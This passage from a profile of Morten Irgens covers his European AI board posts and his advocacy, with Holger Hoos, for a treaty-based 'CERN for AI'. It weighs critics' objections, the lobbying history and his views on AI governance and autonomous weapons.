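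Aurora Universities calls Irgens a co-founder of Adra. Organisations founded Adra, so this presumably means that he acted for CLAIRE in setting it up. The claim is plausible because he was Adra's vice president by 2022, according to the page of CLAIRE's Oslo office. The page dates from his time as dean at Kristiania, which ended no later than that year.

### His seats on the boards

Most of the evidence for his board posts comes from undated biographies, and the only clue to when each was written is the job he held at the time.

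| Organisation | While dean at Kristiania (2019–2022) | While at Copenhagen Business School (from October 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE, now CAIRNE | Vice chair of the board | Board member |
| NORA | Board member | Board member |
| Adra | Vice president | Board member |

Knowledge4Innovation is the source for the vice chairmanship of CLAIRE, and Aurora Universities is the source for the whole last column. It isn't clear whom Irgens represented on NORA's board after he left OsloMet in 2019. He may have kept OsloMet's seat for a time, since he was still advising its rector, or NORA may have changed how it chose its board.

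Irgens no longer appears to be vice president of Adra, since the later biography lists only an ordinary seat for him there. He was reportedly deputy chair of CAIRNE in early 2026, which would fit his earlier post there, but neither biography confirms it. His seats at NORA and Adra are even less certain, because the biography that lists them also places him in Copenhagen, and Kristiania has since listed him as a senior advisor in Oslo.

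## What does he argue about AI in Europe, and how have critics answered?

Irgens's main public argument is that Europe should build a "CERN for AI", a large public research centre modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. He has made it mostly with Holger Hoos, who chairs CAIRNE's board with Irgens as his deputy. Their latest version appeared in Science|Business, a news service on research policy, by 6 February 2026, when CESAER, a European association of technical universities, recommended it in *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026). According to CESAER, the article draws on a December 2025 report by CAIRNE.

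### The argument from 1954

Hoos and Irgens compare AI in Europe today to atomic physics there after the Second World War. Europeans had done much of the groundbreaking work in atomic physics, but scientists were leaving for the United States, where the investment was. No European country alone could match the Americans or the Soviets, so twelve of them pooled their resources and founded CERN by treaty in 1954. Hoos and Irgens argue that European scientists likewise helped to create AI and work in nearly all the leading American companies in the field, yet Europe depends on systems made elsewhere and has become a "technological vassal". They propose that a coalition of EU members and like-minded countries found a research centre on CERN's model.

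The comparison works well for the loss of talent and the cost of acting alone. It is weaker as evidence that a laboratory can end technological dependence. CERN made Europe a leader in particle physics, but it was never meant to supply reactors or weapons, and its convention requires it to make its results generally available. Hoos and Irgens mention that the World Wide Web was born there, but it is an awkward example because American companies made most of the money from it. *Building CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, also calls for such a centre but concedes that the EU largely missed the economic benefits of the internet. A CERN for AI would need a way to turn research into European products. The only one the 2026 article offers is that visiting scientists take knowledge home to their institutions and companies.

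The article credits CERN's success to six features, which CAIRNE had identified:

1. A treaty between governments gives CERN political legitimacy and financial stability.
2. No industry, single country or organisation such as the European Commission controls it directly, and all its money is public.
3. Each member country appoints one scientific and one political delegate to the governing body.
4. The treaty secures large, stable funding, so projects can run for decades and outlast the governments that approved them.
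5. People, money and equipment are in one place, which creates the critical mass for very hard technical problems.
6. Scientists come from all over Europe for a while and then go home, so every member country benefits.

The Commission says it is already delivering something similar. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI, and the Commission has likened two of its plans to one. These are the AI Gigafactories, a series of very large computing centres, and AI for Science, which is largely a set of calls for research proposals. Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words".

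They don't check the plans against their list, but neither plan has its own treaty. The Gigafactories will stand in several countries and depend partly on private money. According to Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025), €20 billion of EU funding is part of a €200 billion package from the EU, industry and other sources. A call for proposals can pay for visits and joint projects, but it creates no permanent laboratory, and its money runs out after a few years.

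Later developments support the complaint about AI for Science. EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026) describes a service launched on 15 October 2026 as a single place where researchers can find people, data, computing power and expertise. The service may well be useful, but it is a guide to resources elsewhere, not a laboratory.

A plan can be good without resembling CERN. The think tank Centre for Future Generations, in *The RAISE trilemma*, praised the Commission's strategy for supporting basic research on safe and robust AI and the use of AI in other sciences. Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's CSC computing centre, told Research Professional News that the EU should make the most of EuroHPC, its existing supercomputing partnership, "instead of reinventing the wheel". That objection applies even more to a new treaty organisation than to the Gigafactories.

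### From a hub to a treaty

Rüland (2025), in *We Need a CERN for AI*, traces the idea to the American psychologist Gary Marcus, who proposed a CERN-like effort in June 2017, and to Philipp Slusallek, who independently reached a similar conclusion that autumn. Slusallek mentioned it to Hoos, and the two of them and Irgens put it in CLAIRE's founding document. Some of the three disliked the name because people associate CERN with a different field and way of working. Rüland doesn't say whether Irgens was one of them.

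The early version differed a good deal from the 2026 one. CLAIRE's undated outline was more detailed than its 2018 call for a hub and regional centres. The hub would have no permanent scientific staff, so that it wouldn't drain talent from the member laboratories. CLAIRE put the cost at about ten times that of a FET Flagship, the EU's largest type of research project at the time, over at least ten years. A Flagship cost roughly €1 billion over ten years, so the plan would have cost about €10 billion, or €1 billion a year, close to CERN's budget.

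The tone was more urgent in CLAIRE's 2023 statement *AI made in Europe*, which Hoos and Irgens prepared with five contributors after ChatGPT appeared. They wrote that European investment in AI had mostly failed, and that the EU had funded many modest projects because it mistakenly believed coordination would make them add up to something large. They wanted publicly owned computing, a public research centre, longer funding for the existing networks, and grants for individual researchers.

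The statement compares AI with the human genome. It says that when the company Celera set out to sequence the genome, governments decided the work was too important to leave to one company and launched a massive public effort. This history is slightly wrong, since the public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and Celera was founded in 1998. The project is also an odd precedent for a central laboratory, because about twenty centres in six countries shared the sequencing. But it does support the point that public money can keep an important technology from becoming one company's property.

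That October, Hoos and Irgens restated the case in Science|Business, writing that Europe's problem was "a lack of scale and focus". They said American companies had concentrated experts, computing power and data on clear objectives, while the Commission had in effect returned its money to the member states in small portions.

| | Early outline | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should act | The EU and national governments | The EU and its members, ideally with the UK, Switzerland and Norway | A coalition of willing countries |
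| Private money | Included | Public funding for the centre | Ruled out |
| Form | A hub with regional centres | A public centre alongside existing networks | One centre, set up by treaty |
| Cost | About ten Flagships | Not stated | Not stated |

The most important change is that in 2026 Hoos and Irgens wanted governments to go ahead without the Commission, whereas in 2023 they still wanted better leadership from it. A treaty would also let Norway, one of CERN's twelve founders, join as a full member.

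### How CLAIRE lobbied for it

Anna-Lena Rüland, a researcher at University College London, studied how the idea reached policymakers in Brussels. She read press reports and policy documents, and interviewed 19 people between October 2023 and February 2024, most of them computer scientists or EU officials. Supporters answered her more readily than opponents, so she asked interviewees to put her in touch with critics and neutral observers. The founders' replies in her study come mostly from Hoos and Slusallek, who let her quote them by name. Irgens is not among the named interviewees.

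In the summary for diplomats in *How to lobby for large international science projects*, Rüland identifies three strategies as particularly useful. CLAIRE won over members of the European Parliament, several of whom backed a central facility during the debates on the AI Act. It kept the idea in the press through interviews and opinion pieces. It also mobilised researchers, think tanks and the public, mainly through events. Irgens contributed most clearly to the press campaign, as co-author of the Science|Business articles, while Hoos approached the parliamentarians himself.

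This got the idea discussed but not adopted. In February 2020 the Commission called for a single "lighthouse" centre for AI, which CLAIRE took as a success, but by 2021 officials were talking about several lighthouses. One CLAIRE member told Rüland that a "distributed lighthouse" made no sense. Rüland blames the failure on division among AI researchers, the founders' inexperience in Brussels, disagreement within the Commission over who should pay, and the name.

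### Does AI research need one place?

Several leading members of ELLIS, the machine-learning network, see no need for a central facility and consider the CERN label misleading. Physicists build their experiments around a particle collider at a fixed site, but AI researchers can use a computer from anywhere, so these critics say that both the machines and the teams can be spread across Europe.

The founders give separate answers about machines and people. On machines, CLAIRE argued in 2023 that leadership in generative AI takes unified computing on a scale Europe doesn't have. Figures from the Centre for Future Generations support this. In early 2025 the most the EU would spend on computing for one AI Factory, the smaller predecessor of a Gigafactory, was €400 million. That would buy and connect about 5,000 of Nvidia's leading chips, while OpenAI and others were building clusters of more than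 100,000. But this is an argument for a few enormous computers. A Gigafactory would meet this need, and researchers in Lisbon and Oslo could share it without moving.

The case for a single site therefore depends on the value of bringing researchers together. Slusallek told Rüland that the founders cared more about gathering top researchers to agree on a few priorities than about hardware. The success of large teams in American companies is some evidence for this approach. CERN's success is weaker evidence, because its scientists had a collider to gather around, and even CERN spreads its data analysis over computing centres in many countries. Listing physical concentration among the six features doesn't show that it would work without a collider.

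ELLIS also feared that a central facility would cut research off from local industry and citizens, absorb much of the EU's funding, and still fail to attract promising young researchers.

CLAIRE's early outline addressed the first of these well, since scientists would return home and regional centres would keep their local ties. The 2026 article keeps the visits but no longer mentions regional centres, which may be a tactical mistake. As Rüland points out, supporters of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) had more success by presenting a central laboratory and a network as complementary. They had also compared their project to CERN, which is awkward for ELLIS because it took EMBL as its model. CERN and EMBL themselves seem to be on good terms. Together with ESO and ILL, they sent the Commission joint comments on a European AI research council in *A European Strategy for AI in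 science* (2025).

A treaty would help with the worry about funding, because members could pay for the centre outside the EU research budget, though the money would still come from the same finance ministries. None of the six features deals with recruitment directly. A centre that takes no private money would have to persuade governments to pay salaries competitive with those at AI companies, or offer researchers something the companies don't.

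### Politics, money and self-interest

Other critics told Rüland that today's politics are not comparable to those that made CERN possible. Hoos and Irgens call the two situations "remarkably similar". That is fair about the need, but less convincing about the means of meeting it, because in 1954 there was no European Commission with its own research programmes and no networks competing for its grants. CERN's supporters also managed to look united, while AI researchers disagree in public.

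A treaty would avoid some of this. According to Rüland, the Commission's research department favours public infrastructure for AI in science, while its digital department wants private companies to contribute. Governments acting by treaty wouldn't have to wait for the two departments to agree, but they would still have to choose a site. When Slusallek raised the idea in the Commission's expert group on AI, some members expected politicians never to agree on a location. The host country keeps the buildings and most of the jobs, though scientists who go home spread knowledge.

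The Centre for Future Generations instead proposes a joint undertaking, a kind of partnership that EU law already allows, with private partners and €30–35 billion for the first three years. This would avoid negotiating a new treaty in a field that changes every few months, but it would also give up the independence from industry and EU institutions that Hoos and Irgens consider essential.

Their case still doesn't adequately address cost. One Commission official told Rüland that CLAIRE's advocacy lacked "evidence" and "facts", and another interviewee thought a proper cost-benefit analysis was missing. CLAIRE and the robotics association euRobotics have since asked for €100 billion for an AI "moonshot" that would include a CERN for AI, but the 2026 article gives no figure, and governments would find it hard to sign a binding treaty without one.

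According to a commentary on illuminem, CLAIRE, euRobotics and the European Association for AI are not disinterested, since their members would benefit hugely from the moonshot. The same is true of CLAIRE's early outline, which asked for money for CLAIRE's own laboratories. The 2026 article at least states both men's positions in CAIRNE, so readers can take that interest into account. ELLIS has interests too. A consultant told Rüland that ELLIS would "give themselves up" by accepting one centre, because it presents itself as a decentralised CERN.

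The Commission's scientific advisers have a rival plan, a distributed institute for AI in science called EDIRAS. Hoos expressed doubts about it the day they published it. In Science|Business' *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science*, the plan's supporters pointed out that his own confederation, CLAIRE, is a distributed organisation. The reply is clever but weak, because CLAIRE has said since 2018 that a network needs a hub.

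Support also comes from outside CAIRNE. Luca Tremolada of the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported on a manifesto calling for a public, independent European research centre for AI. The physicist and Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi had helped bring the scientists behind it together in Bologna, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, signed it. The scientists want a compact institution, which would probably be easier to finance than a second CERN.

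### Governance instead of a pause

Irgens has also taken a position on how to regulate AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *From fear to action*, Baum, Bryson, Dignum and colleagues (2023) replied that the world needed governance rather than a pause. Irgens and Hoos were among the thirteen authors, who all contributed equally.

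They argued that stopping development would leave the effects of existing models in place, and that the EU, the OECD, UNESCO and others were already writing rules. They wanted enforceable duties of accountability and transparency throughout a system's life, and public investment, to keep power from concentrating in a few companies. They also asked whether there should be publicly owned language models, which a CERN for AI could build.

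The contrast between a pause and governance is a little forced, because the open letter also called for outside audits and shared safety protocols, and a pause could give regulators time to catch up. The reply's better point is that safety work can't be left to AI companies or finished in six months.

On catastrophic risk, the thirteen thought that the biggest danger was relatively weak systems in irresponsible hands, rather than strong AI "getting out of control". They named mass manipulation, concentration of power and damage to democracy, among other things. They wrote that talk of losing control of civilisation distracts from such problems, though they accepted that rational debate about long-term risks had a place. This was within weeks of GPT-4's release, and AI systems have become much more capable since, so Irgens may now rank the risks differently.

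He doesn't appear to have published any research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The 2026 article is about sovereignty and doesn't discuss safety, whereas the Centre for Future Generations would make trustworthy AI the main purpose of the centre it proposes. Some people who work on AI safety wouldn't want either centre to come first. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the main bottleneck is enforcement and political will, not research. It calls for an international treaty with red lines, followed by an inspection body like the one for nuclear energy. This proposal is closer to Irgens's views on governance than to his views on the laboratory.

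### Weapons, and what he has written alone

In 2020 Irgens and Christen Krogh published *Våpen som bestemmer selv* ("Weapons that decide for themselves"). The title shows the subject but not whether they wanted a ban, some form of regulation or neither. Irgens discussed the subject again in October 2022, in a public conversation with Lene Grimstad. AI-Cafe's announcement, *Is Artificial Intelligence the future of wars?* (2022), describes a technologist meeting an activist, with Irgens explaining what "killer robots" are and how they work. It includes the questions of whether such weapons are good or bad and whether states should regulate them, but not his answers. The 2023 CLAIRE statement gives military defence as one reason for Europe to develop its own AI, which suggests that he doesn't oppose every military use.

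He took nearly all of these positions jointly, with Hoos on the CERN for AI, Krogh on weapons and twelve others on governance. One article may be his alone, since it is listed on his Science|Business author page but not on Hoos's. In it, he argues that the EU spreads its research money over thousands of poorly aligned projects while member states compete for dominance in AI. He makes much the same argument in his joint articles with Hoos, but here he puts more of the blame on national governments, which would found the CERN for AI under the 2026 article's proposal.
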